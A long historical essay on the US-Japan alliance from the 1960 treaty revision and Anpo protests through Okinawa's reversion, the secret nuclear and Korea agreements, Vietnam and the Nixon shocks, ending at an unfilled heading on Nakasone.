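The notes on prior consultation were Japan's main gain against entrapment. They made certain changes and operations "the subjects of prior consultation" without stating that the United States needed Japan's consent. When the committee's chairman, William Fulbright, asked whether this made Japanese assent a precondition, Herter answered, "It would." Eisenhower had also assured Kishi that the United States did not intend to act against the Japanese government's wishes on matters subject to consultation. Japan's veto therefore depended on American assurances rather than on the text. The notes also did not define a "major" change, and secret understandings between the two governments narrowed the consultation requirement further.

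### Bases in return for protection

The new treaty committed Japan to defend only territory that it administered. Herter explained that the two governments had set this limit because Japan read Article 9 as allowing only self-defence. Japan could fight if someone attacked American bases in Japan, because its own soil would be under attack, but it had no duty to help defend American territory such as Guam or California.

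Okinawa was also outside the commitment, since the United States governed it. In an agreed minute, Japan stressed its concern for the islanders' safety, and the United States said that if the islands were attacked, it would consult Japan at once, defend the islands and do its utmost for their people.

In exchange, Japan provided bases for American forces. When Senator Alexander Wiley asked whether American obligations in the Philippines, Korea and Taiwan made the bases necessary, Herter called them "a very desirable thing". Japan's own forces mattered much less. John Irwin of the Defense Department said they had about 215,000 men, including 165,000 in the army, and could not stop a major attack without outside help. They were still far smaller than the Americans had asked of Ikeda in 1953.

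Theodore Green, the committee's oldest member, complained that the United States was making all the concessions. Herter replied that Japan was firmly allying itself with the West and providing bases for at least ten more years. He also acknowledged to Fulbright that the old treaty gave the United States far greater military privileges. In exchange, Washington gained a Japan more likely to honor the agreement willingly.

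In principle, the written guarantee reduced Japan's risk of abandonment, and consultation reduced its risk of entrapment. Snyder argues that reducing one of these risks usually increases the other, but Japan avoided that tradeoff because the United States was worried about neutralism and willing to give up some freedom of action.

### The case against the treaty

The opposition movement took its name from Anpo, the Japanese abbreviation for the security treaty. It grew out of the fight over a bill to strengthen the police, which Kishi introduced in the autumn of 1958. The bill reminded many people of the prewar police state. Three of his ministers resigned over it, according to Willamette University's *AMPO*, and he withdrew it. The Socialists, unions, students and civic groups that had defeated the bill stayed together and turned against the treaty in the spring of 1959.

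The left still argued mainly that the alliance could draw Japan into an American war, but it now also feared that American bases would make Japan a target for nuclear retaliation. That danger seemed much more real after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960 and it emerged that other U-2s were stationed in Japan.

Opponents also distrusted Kishi. Kapur (2020), in *Japan's Streets of Rage*, notes that he had been vice-minister of munitions in Tojo Hideki's wartime cabinet and had been imprisoned after the war as a suspected war criminal. The Americans released him without trial. He had since tried to break the left-wing teachers' union and revise Article 9. Opponents could easily present the treaty as another step towards remilitarising Japan, although its text contained no new duty to fight abroad.

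The government argued that the new treaty was better for Japan than the old one. Fulbright's questions brought out a weakness in the opposition's position. If the Diet rejected the new treaty, the old one, which had no exit clause, would stay in force. The Socialists wanted neither treaty and would have relied on the United Nations, but they lacked the seats to form a government that could repudiate the old one. Their position did have a logic, since Japan had signed the first treaty under occupation, whereas signing the second meant freely choosing the alliance for at least ten years.

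Herter cited elections as proof that most Japanese wanted a long-term association with the United States. In the upper house election of June 1959, when the treaty was the main national issue, the LDP had risen from 127 seats to 132, and the Socialists' share of the vote had fallen by about 4 percentage points. But in polling on the eve of the 1960 crisis, 59 per cent of respondents favoured neutrality and only 14 per cent the military alliance. Voters could prefer neutrality and still elect the LDP for its economic record or its support for farmers, so the elections did not show that the treaty was popular.

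### May and June 1960

The Socialists held up the treaty in the Diet for months, with some help from Kishi's rivals in the LDP. The session was due to end on 26 May. Eisenhower was to arrive on 19 June, in what would have been the first visit to Japan by a sitting American president. A treaty approved by the lower house would pass without an upper house vote after thirty days, provided that the Diet was still in session.

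On 19 May the LDP suddenly moved to extend the session by fifty days. Socialist members sat in the corridors and trapped the speaker, Kiyose Ichiro, in his office. At 11 p.m. he called in 500 police officers, who carried the Socialists away one by one on live television. Kiyose reached the rostrum at 11:48, and the LDP members present passed the extension. Just after midnight he opened a new sitting and called a vote on the treaty itself, which few people, even in the LDP, had expected. The opposition's half of the chamber was empty. Herter told the Senate committee that about 25 LDP members also abstained.

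The vote changed the protests because people who had taken no interest in the treaty, or even supported it, thought Kishi had abused the Diet. Kapur describes the movement from then on as more against Kishi than against the treaty. Police counted 62,000 demonstrators in Tokyo on 26 May and about 202,000 nationwide. Herter told senators on 7 June that the same left-wing groups as before were responsible and that there were no reports of spontaneous public participation. This was wrong, or soon became so, as housewives marched with prams, office workers cheered from their windows, and conservative newspapers called for Kishi to resign.

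The union federation Sohyo organised general strikes on 4, 15 and 22 June. Kapur gives 6.4 million strikers for 15 June, while Jesty cites Sohyo's figure of 6.2 million for 22 June and calls that strike the largest of the three. An organiser's count is likely to be too high, but both figures are far above the police totals for street demonstrations.

On 10 June Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport to prepare for the president's visit. More than 6,000 protesters surrounded the car carrying him and Ambassador MacArthur. They cracked its windows and climbed on its roof, and a US Marine helicopter rescued the two men after more than an hour. The Socialist chairman, Asanuma Inejiro, claimed that the Americans had driven into the crowd on purpose. Japanese newspapers ridiculed him, but according to Kapur, a declassified dispatch from MacArthur later confirmed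 his claim.

On the afternoon of 15 June, right-wing counter-protesters used trucks and nail-studded posts to attack artists and actors marching outside the Diet, injuring eighty people. On the other side of the compound, students from the radical federation Zengakuren broke through the south gate. Police drove them back at about seven o'clock. Kanba Michiko, a 22-year-old student at the University of Tokyo, died in the clash. Kapur writes that the crowd trampled her, though others have blamed police violence. The fighting lasted until after midnight. Jesty's *Hope Deferred*, also for MIT Visualizing Cultures, counts 200 students arrested and 600 in hospital. All seven major daily newspapers then published a joint editorial condemning violence.

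The head of the national police told Kishi that he could not guarantee Eisenhower's safety. Kishi wanted to call out the SDF and told the Americans that about 2,000 soldiers were already on alert. His defence chief, Akagi Munenori, refused to support him because he feared that troops on the streets would provoke an uprising. On 16 June Kishi asked Eisenhower to postpone the visit and indicated that he would resign once ratification was complete. The visit never took place. The SDF have not had to confront a political protest on that scale since.

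Some 330,000 people filled the streets around the Diet on 18 June, and many were still there when the treaty passed automatically at midnight. The US Senate approved it on 22 June, and it took effect the next day. Kishi left office on 15 July. Kapur cites one estimate that 30 million people, about a third of the population, took part in the protests in some way. The protests forced Kishi out and led to the cancellation of Eisenhower's visit, but the treaty is still in force.

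### American money for Japanese politicians

The CIA was secretly helping the treaty's supporters. Before the lower house election of May 1958, the Eisenhower administration authorised it to give money and electoral advice to a few pro-American conservatives. In 1959 the administration approved a second programme, which cost $75,000 for 1960, to split moderates from the Socialists and create a friendlier opposition. A broader programme of propaganda and "social action" against the far left received $450,000 in 1964. According to a State Department note, the party subsidies ended early that year because Japanese politics had become more stable and the subsidies were not worth the risk of exposure.

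These payments became public in 1994, when the New York Times interviewed former officials. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Reportedly Paid Millions to Japan's LDP* summarised the New York Times report that the CIA had given the party millions of dollars at the party's request. The official note describes the support for conservatives as modest and claims that candidates believed the money came from American businessmen. U. Alexis Johnson, ambassador from 1966 to 1969, also contradicted the official end date, saying in Deseret News' *CIA spent millions to back right wing in Japan, ex-agents say* (1994) that the payments continued after he left Tokyo. "We were financing a party on our side," he said.

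The American government formally admitted the programme only in July 2006, as The Japan Times' *U.S. admits CIA gave LDP money in 1950s, 1960s* (2006) reported. The LDP denied receiving anything. According to the History News Network, intelligence officials had delayed the volume of official papers for more than seven years, and it appeared without the documents on the covert operations. The total and the recipients therefore remain uncertain.

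It is hard to show that the payments changed much. Moderate Socialists left to form the Democratic Socialist Party in January 1960, but they had their own quarrels with the party's left, and in May they boycotted the treaty vote with the rest of the opposition. The LDP had rich Japanese backers and would probably have won its elections anyway. The payments still weaken the claim that Japan chose the alliance freely, because voters did not know that a foreign government was paying some of the politicians who argued for it.

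### Ikeda's turn to growth

Business leaders had pressed for Kishi to resign, and some top bankers asked for Ikeda, the former finance minister, to replace him. Ikeda became prime minister on 19 July. He adopted what he called a "low posture" towards the opposition, dropped Kishi's plans to revise the constitution and promised to double the national income within ten years, which required growth of about 7.2 per cent a year. His government planned tax cuts and heavy public investment in roads, ports and other facilities that industry needed. Ikeda had been promoting income doubling since 1959, so it was not simply a response to the protests, but it gave the LDP something to talk about other than the treaty.

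The change of subject worked quickly. A month after a seventeen-year-old right-wing extremist stabbed Asanuma to death at a public debate in October, the LDP won 296 of the 467 seats in the lower house, nine more than under Kishi in 1958. Graduates found jobs more easily in 1960 than in any other postwar year, and the magazine *Shukan Bunshun* had already told its readers in late June that the protests were over and it was time to look for a job. Growth then so far exceeded the plan that national income doubled in about seven years.

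Some historians say the bargain was settled under Ikeda's government rather than Yoshida's. Until 1960 it had powerful opponents on the right and the left. Hatoyama and Kishi wanted to amend Article 9 and rearm more fully, while the Socialists wanted to end the alliance. The crisis of 1960 weakened both alternatives. LDP leaders had seen the turmoil that could follow when a prime minister associated with rearmament forced a military treaty through the Diet, and the left had failed to stop that treaty with the largest protests in Japan's modern history. When the treaty's ten-year term expired in June 1970, Sato's government ignored a new round of demonstrations and let the treaty continue.

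## Okinawa, the bases and the secret agreements

Neither the guarantee of 1960 nor prior consultation covered Okinawa, because Article 3 of the peace treaty had left the islands under American rule. Under the article, Japan agreed to accept any American proposal to make them a United Nations trust territory. Until then the United States could exercise "all and any powers of administration, legislation and jurisdiction" there. It never made such a proposal, so this interim arrangement lasted twenty years. Dulles said at San Francisco that Japan kept "residual sovereignty", which gave it a claim to the islands' return but no part in governing them.

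### American rule, 1945–1972

American forces on the mainland mostly took over the old Japanese army's sites, and the state owns about 87 per cent of the land they use there. In Okinawa, they also seized private and municipal land after the battle of 1945, and the state owns about 24 per cent (Okinawa Prefecture, 2026). In the 1950s, troops with bulldozers evicted farmers who refused to leave. In 1956, an American plan to pay landowners a single lump sum, which they saw as a forced sale, set off protests across the islands. The Americans dropped the plan two years later and paid higher rents.

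Okinawans elected a legislature, but an American general, the high commissioner, could veto its laws. The United States appointed the head of the local government until 1968. Okinawans had no members in the Diet until November 1970, so they had no vote on the 1960 treaty. Their courts could not try American personnel for crimes, and the high commissioner could remove other cases from those courts. In 1966 he removed two, one about a legislator's disputed seat and the other about a tax on imported fish.

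As opposition to bases grew on the mainland, the Marines moved from their camps there to Okinawa in the mid-1950s, and in June 1957 Eisenhower promised Kishi that all American ground combat troops would leave the mainland. American commanders also had more freedom on Okinawa. A State Department memorandum of July 1961 listed it among the places where nothing restricted American military action, according to a panel of scholars that the Foreign Ministry appointed in 2009 to investigate secret agreements with the United States. The United States kept about 800 nuclear weapons on Okinawa around 1960 and about 1,300 in 1967.

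Opposition to the bases continued after they were moved. In January 1958 voters in Naha, the capital, elected a mayor critical of the Americans. Dulles told Ambassador MacArthur that the United States could not safely maintain its existing position in Japan and Okinawa, and the panel counts events in Okinawa among the reasons Dulles accepted a new treaty later that year. Okinawan protest thus helped the mainland get better terms in a treaty that did not cover Okinawa.

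### The bargain over reversion

Sato Eisaku, prime minister from 1964, made Okinawa's return his main aim. In December 1967, during a Diet debate about the return of the Bonin Islands, he said that Japan would not possess or make nuclear weapons or let them into the country. These became the three non-nuclear principles. They were government policy rather than law, and Sato soon paired them with reliance on the American nuclear deterrent. In March 1969 he committed himself to getting Okinawa back without nuclear weapons and on the same terms as the mainland, which meant that prior consultation would apply there too.

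The Nixon administration was more willing to remove nuclear weapons from Okinawa than it let the Japanese know. According to a presidential directive of 28 May 1969, included in Wampler's (2009) collection of declassified American documents, Nixon wanted to keep the weapons there but would consider withdrawing them at the end of the talks. In return, he wanted satisfactory terms on other matters and the right to store the weapons on Okinawa in an emergency or move them through the islands.

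Sato negotiated the nuclear question through Wakaizumi Kei, a professor who bypassed the Foreign Ministry and dealt directly with Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. The two men also discussed Japanese textile exports. On the telephone, Wakaizumi used the name Yoshida, and they called the nuclear question "Item 1". Wakaizumi's memoirs describe a plan for Nixon and Sato to slip away from their officials and sign a secret minute. His calls with Kissinger on 15 and 19 November 1969 closely match that account.

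The public communiqué of 21 November promised that Okinawa would be returned in a way consistent with Japan's policy on nuclear weapons, "without prejudice" to the American position on prior consultation. In the secret minute, Nixon stated that in a "great emergency" the United States would need to bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa, after prior consultation, and that it expected a favourable answer. Sato promised to meet the requirement "without delay". Wakaizumi published the text in 1994. Sato's family disclosed in 2009 that his signed copy had been in his desk at home.

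Japan regained Okinawa on 15 May 1972, and the Americans had removed the nuclear weapons by June. The two governments had told the public that the United States would pay to restore the land it was returning to its owners. Japan secretly covered the $4 million cost by including it in the $320 million it was paying under the reversion agreement. Two officials, Yoshino Bunroku and Richard Sneider, initialled a summary of their discussion dated 12 June 1971. Nishiyama Takichi, a reporter for the *Mainichi*, obtained Foreign Ministry cables about the payment. The courts convicted both him and the ministry secretary who had given him the cables. The government continued to deny the deal, though Yoshino confirmed it in 2006.

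### The bases since 1972

Okinawa has about 0.6 per cent of Japan's land. According to Okinawa Prefecture, it had 70.3 per cent of the land that American forces use exclusively in January 2025, up from 58.7 per cent at reversion. The area in Okinawa shrank over that time, from the roughly 28,000 hectares given in *Okinawa’s US Military Base Burden Little Changed Since Reversion 50 Years Ago* to 18,454. Okinawa's share rose because base land in the rest of Japan shrank proportionally more, by about three-fifths, as the prefecture's percentages imply.

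Okinawa's share of base land falls to 19.1 per cent if the count includes sites that Japan manages and American forces use for limited periods, according to the prefecture's statistics for March 2022. The higher figure, which excludes those sites, better measures the permanent burden. Bases used only by American forces cover 8.09 per cent of Okinawa and 0.02 per cent of the rest of the country, the prefecture also reports.

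The longest dispute concerns Futenma, a Marine air station in the middle of the city of Ginowan. After three American servicemen raped a twelve-year-old girl in 1995, the two governments agreed to return the site once Japan had built a replacement. They chose Henoko, on the coast further north, where Japan is filling in part of the sea. In a 2019 prefectural referendum, about 72 per cent of voters opposed the landfill. Okinawa's governors fought it in the courts until December 2023, when the central government won the power to approve a design change in the governor's place.

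On 13 September 2026 the LDP-backed candidate, Koja Genta, defeated Governor Tamaki Denny. Koja is the first governor in twelve years not to oppose moving the Futenma base to Henoko, according to Fakti.bg's *Okinawa requests a date for the return of the US Futenma base*. In October he accepted the Marines' Osprey aircraft at Futenma, which earlier governors had opposed because of accidents and noise, according to Xinhua's *Governor of Japan's Okinawa accepts U.S. Osprey deployment, reverses longtime stance* (2026).

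Koja has not obtained a date for Futenma's return. The day after Koja's victory, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara Minoru called Henoko "the only viable solution" but declined to give a date, according to *Japan Sees Futenma Move to Henoko as Only Viable Solution*. The replacement was still under construction, and the official timetable was 2036 or later. In November, Kihara said that a council on reducing Futenma's burden might meet by the end of the year, for the first time since April 2019 (*Japan to Hold Council on Futenma Base Issues by Year-End* (2026)).

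The election may not mean that residents now want the new base. Inamine Keiichi, a former governor who also had LDP support, said nine days before the vote that a majority remained opposed (*Many Residents Against Futenma Relocation within Okinawa*).

### Nuclear-armed ships and the third principle

In the Diet debate on the 1960 treaty, the defence chief, Akagi Munenori, said that the United States would have to consult Japan before a nuclear-armed ship entered port. American officials disagreed and relied on an unpublished document, the Record of Discussion, which Fujiyama and MacArthur had initialled on 6 January 1960. It required consultation over the "introduction" of nuclear weapons into Japan but left "present procedures" for visits by American warships unchanged, and those procedures had never required a ship to disclose whether it carried nuclear weapons.

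The Japanese negotiators seem to have understood the second clause as a routine point about harbour notices. But their own draft of July 1958 had required Japan's consent even for weapons on ships and aircraft making temporary visits, so they knew nuclear-armed ships were a problem. MacArthur told American naval leaders that Japan's government "would never bring it up" and would refuse if asked directly. The panel concluded that both sides had deliberately left the matter vague.

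In January 1958 the United States adopted a policy of neither confirming nor denying where its nuclear weapons were, which would have made an open agreement difficult. If it had to consult Japan only about nuclear-armed ships, the presence or absence of a request would reveal whether a ship was armed. Japan could therefore have enforced its public position only by keeping out the whole Seventh Fleet or by persuading Washington to make an exception to the policy.

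Any real misunderstanding ended in April 1963. Prime Minister Ikeda had just told the Diet that he would not let nuclear-armed ships into port. The American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, went through the document with Foreign Minister Ohira Masayoshi and explained that "introduction" meant placing or installing weapons on Japanese soil. Reischauer reported that Ohira accepted this. The panel doubts that one conversation, for which Ohira had not prepared, could settle how to interpret a treaty, but Japan did not object then or later.

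Sato's third principle, not letting nuclear weapons into Japan, therefore had no effect on ships from the start. Most Japanese took it to mean that a ship could not bring nuclear weapons into Yokosuka. Ministers argued that no weapons could have come in because the United States had never asked for consultation. But American officials did not think they had to ask, so the lack of a request was not evidence that the ships carried no nuclear weapons.

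In 1972 the US Navy wanted to base an aircraft carrier at Yokosuka. The State Department feared that the Japanese would distinguish between a visit and a home port. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird refused to station the ship there without nuclear weapons. Wampler quotes him as writing that it was not in Japan's interest "to belabor the issue with the one ally that is underwriting their security". The carrier *Midway* arrived the following year. According to the panel, American officials treated its stationing as a series of "extended visits" and so did not consult Japan.

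The problem largely disappeared in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American ships.

### Korea and wartime command

Kishi's government told voters that the United States would have to consult Japan before launching combat operations from its bases. A second secret document of January 1960, the Korea Minute, made an exception for the war that seemed most likely. If North Korea or China broke the armistice and attacked the United Nations forces in Korea, American forces under UN command "may be used" from Japan at once. MacArthur had raised the exception in July 1959, nine months into the talks. Japanese officials objected that it would weaken the domestic effect of the new right to consultation, but gave way in December.

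They had some reason to agree. They thought South Korea's fate affected Japan's safety, and an attack might leave no time to consult. The panel suspects that MacArthur also wanted the promise in writing in case the LDP lost power. If so, the minute was partly meant to bind a future government that Japanese voters might elect because it opposed such operations.

Sato tried to replace the minute with a public statement. In Washington in November 1969, he said that if South Korea came under attack, Japan would decide on the use of its bases "positively and promptly". The Americans welcomed this but did not formally cancel the minute, though the panel considers it no longer in effect in practice.

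Yoshida made the earliest of these secret commitments. During the talks on the Administrative Agreement, American officials wanted a clause placing Japanese forces under an American commander in wartime, but the published text provided only for consultation. On 23 July 1952 Yoshida told General Mark Clark and Ambassador Robert Murphy that an emergency would require a single commander, who should be an American. He asked them to keep this secret because of its likely effect on the Japanese public, and he repeated the assurance in February 1954. The historian Koseki Shoichi found the American records and published them in 1981.

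The law that founded the SDF later in 1954 gave supreme command to the prime minister. Yoshida's oral promise, known from American records, is weak evidence of what later cabinets would have done. Still, he privately gave the Americans what his negotiators had kept out of the published agreement, while he was resisting their demands for a larger army.

### The inquiry of 2010

The Democratic Party of Japan, which defeated the LDP in August 2009, had promised to investigate the secret agreements. Foreign Minister Okada Katsuya first had officials search 4,423 files. They found copies of both documents of January 1960, but described the dispute over ships as a difference of perception between the two governments (the ministry's internal report). A panel of six scholars under Kitaoka Shinichi of the University of Tokyo reviewed the officials' work and reported on 9 March 2010. It defined a secret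 pact in the narrow sense as a written agreement, hidden from the public, that differed in important ways from the published terms, and in the broad sense as one that could be tacit.

| Agreement | The panel's finding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed ships in port | Secret pact in the broad sense | The governments never agreed on what the text meant, but they cooperated in keeping the visits quiet |
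| Combat operations in a Korean war | Secret pact in the narrow sense | The minute waived consultation in writing |
| Nuclear weapons back to Okinawa | Not necessarily a secret pact | The minute went little further than the communiqué and probably did not bind Sato's successors |
| Costs of reversion | Secret pact in the broad sense | The understanding committed public money but did not appear in the reversion agreement |

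The Japanese Communist Party, whose chairman had revealed the contents of the Record of Discussion in 2000, objected to the first finding. It argued that the record was an explicit agreement on ships, and that by denying this the panel had let the government avoid confronting Washington (Japanese Communist Party (2010)). The evidence favours the panel on what happened in 1960. Thomas Shoesmith, an American diplomat, told the Foreign Ministry in 1977 that he had found no sign that American negotiators had explained their interpretation to the Japanese. Wampler also thinks the arrangement on ships is better described as an "understanding" than as a formal agreement.

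The panel's finding on Okinawa is harder to defend. The communiqué left open how Japan would respond if the United States asked to bring nuclear weapons back, but in the minute Sato promised to agree. That difference is important under the panel's own definition. Wampler had counted the minute among the secret agreements, and *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift* (Tanaka, 2010) reports that Okada also considered it one. The panel's point about Sato's successors is stronger, since he apparently told none of them about the minute. Japan might therefore not have kept the promise, but Sato had still made it.

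The scholar Gabe Masaaki had found in American records that the hidden costs of reversion went well beyond the $4 million the panel examined. They included a large interest-free deposit at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Japan's finance ministry acknowledged the deposit a few days after the panel reported.

Japan's records also have suspicious gaps. The panel found no minutes of the almost daily talks on Korea in late 1959. It called for an inquiry into the missing papers after a newspaper reported that officials had ordered some of them destroyed before a freedom-of-information law took effect in 2001.

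### Whether secrecy protected the bargain

The panel traced the secret agreements to the bargain itself. Japan relied on the United States for its security, while the United States needed Japanese bases to defend other Asian countries as well, and most Japanese strongly opposed nuclear weapons. In 1960 an open American demand for port access might well have wrecked the treaty talks. Foreign Minister Miyazawa Kiichi told the American ambassador in 1975 that if Japan admitted the truth, protesters would block American ships from Yokosuka and Sasebo. The danger to an alliance was real, as the United States later suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand after it refused visits by ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons.

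But some Japanese leaders thought they could tell the public. In 1974 a retired American admiral, Gene LaRocque, told Congress that ships did not unload their nuclear weapons before entering Japanese ports. Ohira, by then finance minister, wanted to settle the matter, and the Foreign Ministry drafted a plan to announce that consultation did not normally cover port calls. Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei resigned that December, however, and his successor dropped the plan. In 1981 Reischauer described the arrangement in a newspaper interview. In a *Yomiuri* poll the next month, 77 per cent of respondents did not believe that the government was keeping nuclear weapons out. The alliance survived this suspicion, but an official admission would have been more dangerous to it, because the government would have had to either stop the visits or abandon the third principle.

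Secrecy became much harder to justify after 1991, when the American ships no longer carried nuclear weapons, yet LDP governments kept denying the agreements for another eighteen years. These later denials mainly protected the reputation of the party and the foreign ministry. In 2009 Murata Ryohei, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, revealed that each vice-minister had passed the secret on to the next. "The Japanese government has been lying to its people," he said, as quoted in *Revealing "Secret U.S.-Japan Nuclear Understandings"*.

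Klingner (2010) warned in *Politics of Well-Known Japanese “Secrets” Risk American Nuclear Umbrella* that the inquiry could endanger American nuclear protection. Okada kept the three principles, and the alliance continued. But by 2010 the Americans no longer needed to bring nuclear weapons into Japanese ports, so this outcome does not show that disclosure would have been safe in 1960 or 1974. The Japan Institute of International Affairs noted reports that the government was considering whether Japan should always refuse if the United States asked to bring nuclear weapons in, a question that returned in the debate of 2026.

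Secrecy probably protected the bargain in its early years by hiding how much autonomy Japan had given up. Kishi presented prior consultation as Japan's safeguard against being drawn into American wars, but voters could not know that it excluded a new Korean war or, as the Americans saw it, nuclear-armed ships in port. The concealment also weakened Japan's position with Washington. A prime minister who had told the public about these exceptions could have used public anger to bargain for narrower ones, much as Yoshida had used public opposition to resist rearmament.

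## Vietnam, the Nixon shocks and Japan's own diplomacy, 1965–1981

The Vietnam War gave Japan reason to fear entrapment, because American forces fought it from bases that Japan provided. Between 1969 and 1973 Japan also had reason to fear abandonment, as President Nixon changed American policy on Asia, China and the dollar with little or no warning to Tokyo. Japan stayed in the alliance and tied its defence planning more closely to the United States, but also began to conduct more of its own diplomacy.

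### The bases and the Vietnam War

American forces used Japan as a rear base for the Vietnam War, as they had for the Korean War. According to an essay published by positions politics, two large naval bases, six air bases and more than 140 smaller sites on the mainland served the two wars, along with another 80 on Okinawa. The first American troops to go to Vietnam left from Okinawa. In 1965 Admiral Grant Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, said, "Without Okinawa, we could not have continued the combat in Vietnam," according to a 2010 opinion column in The Japan Times, *Where's the spirit of Japan's troublemaking coffee house hobbits*.

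The United States never consulted Japan under the 1960 notes about these operations. It did not have to for Okinawa, which it still governed. On the mainland, the Japanese government accepted that ships and aircraft leaving for Vietnam were only moving from one place to another and would receive their combat orders later. Under this interpretation, the United States could send forces from Japan to any war without prior consultation, as long as they stopped on the way.

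In November 1968 a B-52 bomber crashed at Kadena, the large air base on Okinawa. Residents demanded the bombers' withdrawal and threatened a general strike for 4 February 1969. Japan tacitly accepted an American decision that year not to tell residents that the B-52s were flying combat missions from the island, according to diplomatic records described by The Japan Times (2014). Some Okinawans drove buses on American bases in South Vietnam, and others died working on American supply ships.

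Japan sent no troops to Vietnam, while South Korea sent about 300,000. Article 9 gave Prime Minister Sato a ready reason to refuse, but he supported the war politically. Kan (2002) connects his support to Okinawa, which Washington was unlikely to return while it needed its bases there for the war. Sato also feared that the opposition would turn anti-war feeling against the security treaty, which either country could end from 1970. Many Japanese conservatives privately doubted that the Americans could win a war that reminded them of the Imperial Army's campaigns in China.

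Like the Korean War, the Vietnam War brought orders from American forces for Japanese goods and repairs. It also helped Japanese companies sell more to the United States and the rest of Asia. The military orders mattered less this time because Japan's economy was much larger and no longer so short of dollars.

The best-known anti-war group was Beheiren, the Citizens' League for Peace in Vietnam, which the novelist Oda Makoto helped found in 1965. In 1960 the left had mainly warned that the alliance would endanger Japan. Oda instead argued that the Japanese, who remembered themselves as victims of the last war, were now helping to attack the Vietnamese. Beheiren claimed to have helped about twenty American deserters, including four sailors from the aircraft carrier *Intrepid* who reached Sweden through the Soviet Union in 1967. Its members also bought single shares in Mitsubishi so they could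 challenge the company at shareholders' meetings about its part in the war.

In the talks on Okinawa, the Americans tried to ensure that consultation would not restrict them after the island's return. In June 1969 an American official said that Japan's answer should always be "yes", according to Japan Press Weekly, a Communist Party publication. The communiqué that November did not go that far, but it provided that if the war was still going on in 1972, Okinawa's return would not affect American efforts in South Vietnam. Sato also called Taiwan's security "important" to Japan and promised a positive attitude to the use of bases to defend Taiwan.

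Japan was only partly entrapped in the Vietnam War. The United States used bases on Japanese territory to support a war that many Japanese opposed, but no Japanese troops fought in it and nobody attacked the bases.

### The Guam Doctrine

On 25 July 1969, in *Informal Remarks in Guam With Newsmen*, Nixon (1969) said that the United States would keep its treaty commitments in Asia but that he expected Asian countries to take over more of their own defence, except against a major power with nuclear weapons. Like Japan, he feared entrapment, and he wanted to avoid making Asian countries so dependent on the United States that they dragged it into another war like Vietnam.

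The treaty and the "nuclear umbrella", the American promise to deter a nuclear attack on Japan, remained in place, but American help against other threats became less certain. Nixon's later report on the policy, in the University of Groningen's *The Application of the Nixon Doctrine*, lists substantial cuts in the American presence in Japan and Okinawa, as well as in Korea, Thailand and the Philippines.

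Some American officials thought Japan was getting too much from the arrangement. In a telegram quoted by the Nixon Foundation, William Porter, the ambassador to South Korea, wrote that the United States fed the cow and held an umbrella over Japan "while it does the milking".

### The China announcement

In the late 1950s Japan's ambassador in Washington, Asakai Koichiro, told colleagues about a recurring dream in which the United States reversed its China policy without telling Japan. On 15 July 1971 Nixon announced on television that he would visit Beijing, where Kissinger had just been. U. Alexis Johnson, by then a senior State Department official, reached Asakai's successor, Ushiba Nobuhiko, by telephone only minutes before the broadcast. "Alex, the Asakai nightmare has happened," Ushiba said, according to Schaller's *The Nixon 'Shocks' And U.S.-Japan Strategic Relations, 1969-74*.

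Schaller writes that Sato heard the news three minutes before Nixon spoke, as he left a cabinet meeting that had reaffirmed Japan's support for Taiwan. But in a letter to the Australian prime minister on 19 July, quoted in the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Cablegram to Canberra*, Sato wrote that he had known "a few hours in advance". The shorter time is more likely, because it fits Johnson's late call to Ushiba and Sato had reason to appear better informed than he was. A week earlier, Defense Secretary Laird had assured him that the United States planned no basic change in its China policy.

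Yoshida had promised in 1951 to deal with Taipei instead of Beijing, largely to satisfy the US Senate, and his successors had done the same. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Ushiba explained the damage to Johnson on 18 July. Sato had based his policy on what Ushiba called the "Yoshida tradition" of close collaboration with Washington, especially on China, and his opponents could now say that the Americans had suddenly undercut it. They could also argue that Japan should no longer believe American assurances about removing nuclear weapons from Okinawa.

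Ushiba accepted Nixon's reasons for secrecy, but Kissinger could have trusted Sato with a day's notice, as he had trusted him with the secret minute on nuclear weapons. The State Department's historians write that the administration was willing to take its allies for granted while it dealt with its adversaries. Sato, in tears, told the Australian politician Gough Whitlam that he had done everything the Americans asked and "they have let me down".

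Sato still followed Washington. That October Japan voted for an American resolution to keep Taiwan's seat in the United Nations, although his government expected it to fail. Schaller thinks Sato backed it because he wanted the Senate to approve Okinawa's return and hoped to soften American demands on trade.

### Textiles, the dollar and soybeans

The trade dispute had begun because Nixon wanted to limit imports of synthetic textiles from Japan. American textile companies, which had contributed generously to his 1968 campaign, wanted them kept out. In the autumn of 1969, Kissinger and Wakaizumi, Sato's private envoy, agreed that Sato would limit textile exports and Nixon would return Okinawa without nuclear weapons.

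Sato did not consult the manufacturers or MITI, whose cooperation he needed, because he feared people would accuse him of selling out the industry to get Okinawa back. Two days before Sato arrived in Washington, Wakaizumi told Kissinger that Sato could not announce the limits there. Sato then privately promised Nixon that he would carry them out. One American official remembered Sato saying only that he would do his best, but Nixon and Kissinger took this as a firm commitment. Sato apologised a year later and promised again, with no result.

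In March 1971 the Japanese textile industry offered its own three-year limits on exports to the United States, which it had worked out with Wilbur Mills, a leading Democrat in Congress. Nixon rejected the limits as too lenient and was furious that Japan had dealt with a political rival. He threatened to impose quotas under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Japan agreed to American terms on 15 October, hours before the quotas would have taken effect.

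By then Nixon had delivered a larger shock. On 15 August he ended the exchange of dollars for gold, to stop foreign governments from draining American gold reserves, and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, which applied to more than 90 per cent of Japan's exports. He wanted other countries to raise the value of their currencies, and he told aides he meant to "stick it to" Japan. At a meeting in September, Japanese ministers answered that the United States should devalue the dollar and correct its deficit at home.

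In December the main industrial countries agreed on new exchange rates. The yen rose by 16.9 per cent, from 360 to about 308 to the dollar, and the United States dropped the surcharge. Japan kept the new rate until February 1973, when it let the yen float.

In June 1973 Nixon stopped soybean exports to hold down American food prices. Japan bought about nine-tenths of its soybeans from the United States and used them for tofu, miso, soy sauce and animal feed. The administration soon replaced the ban with partial limits, which it removed that autumn. The shortage was brief, but Japanese officials learned from the embargo that an ally could cut off food, and Japan later paid to develop soybean farming in Brazil.

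### Nakasone's autonomous defence

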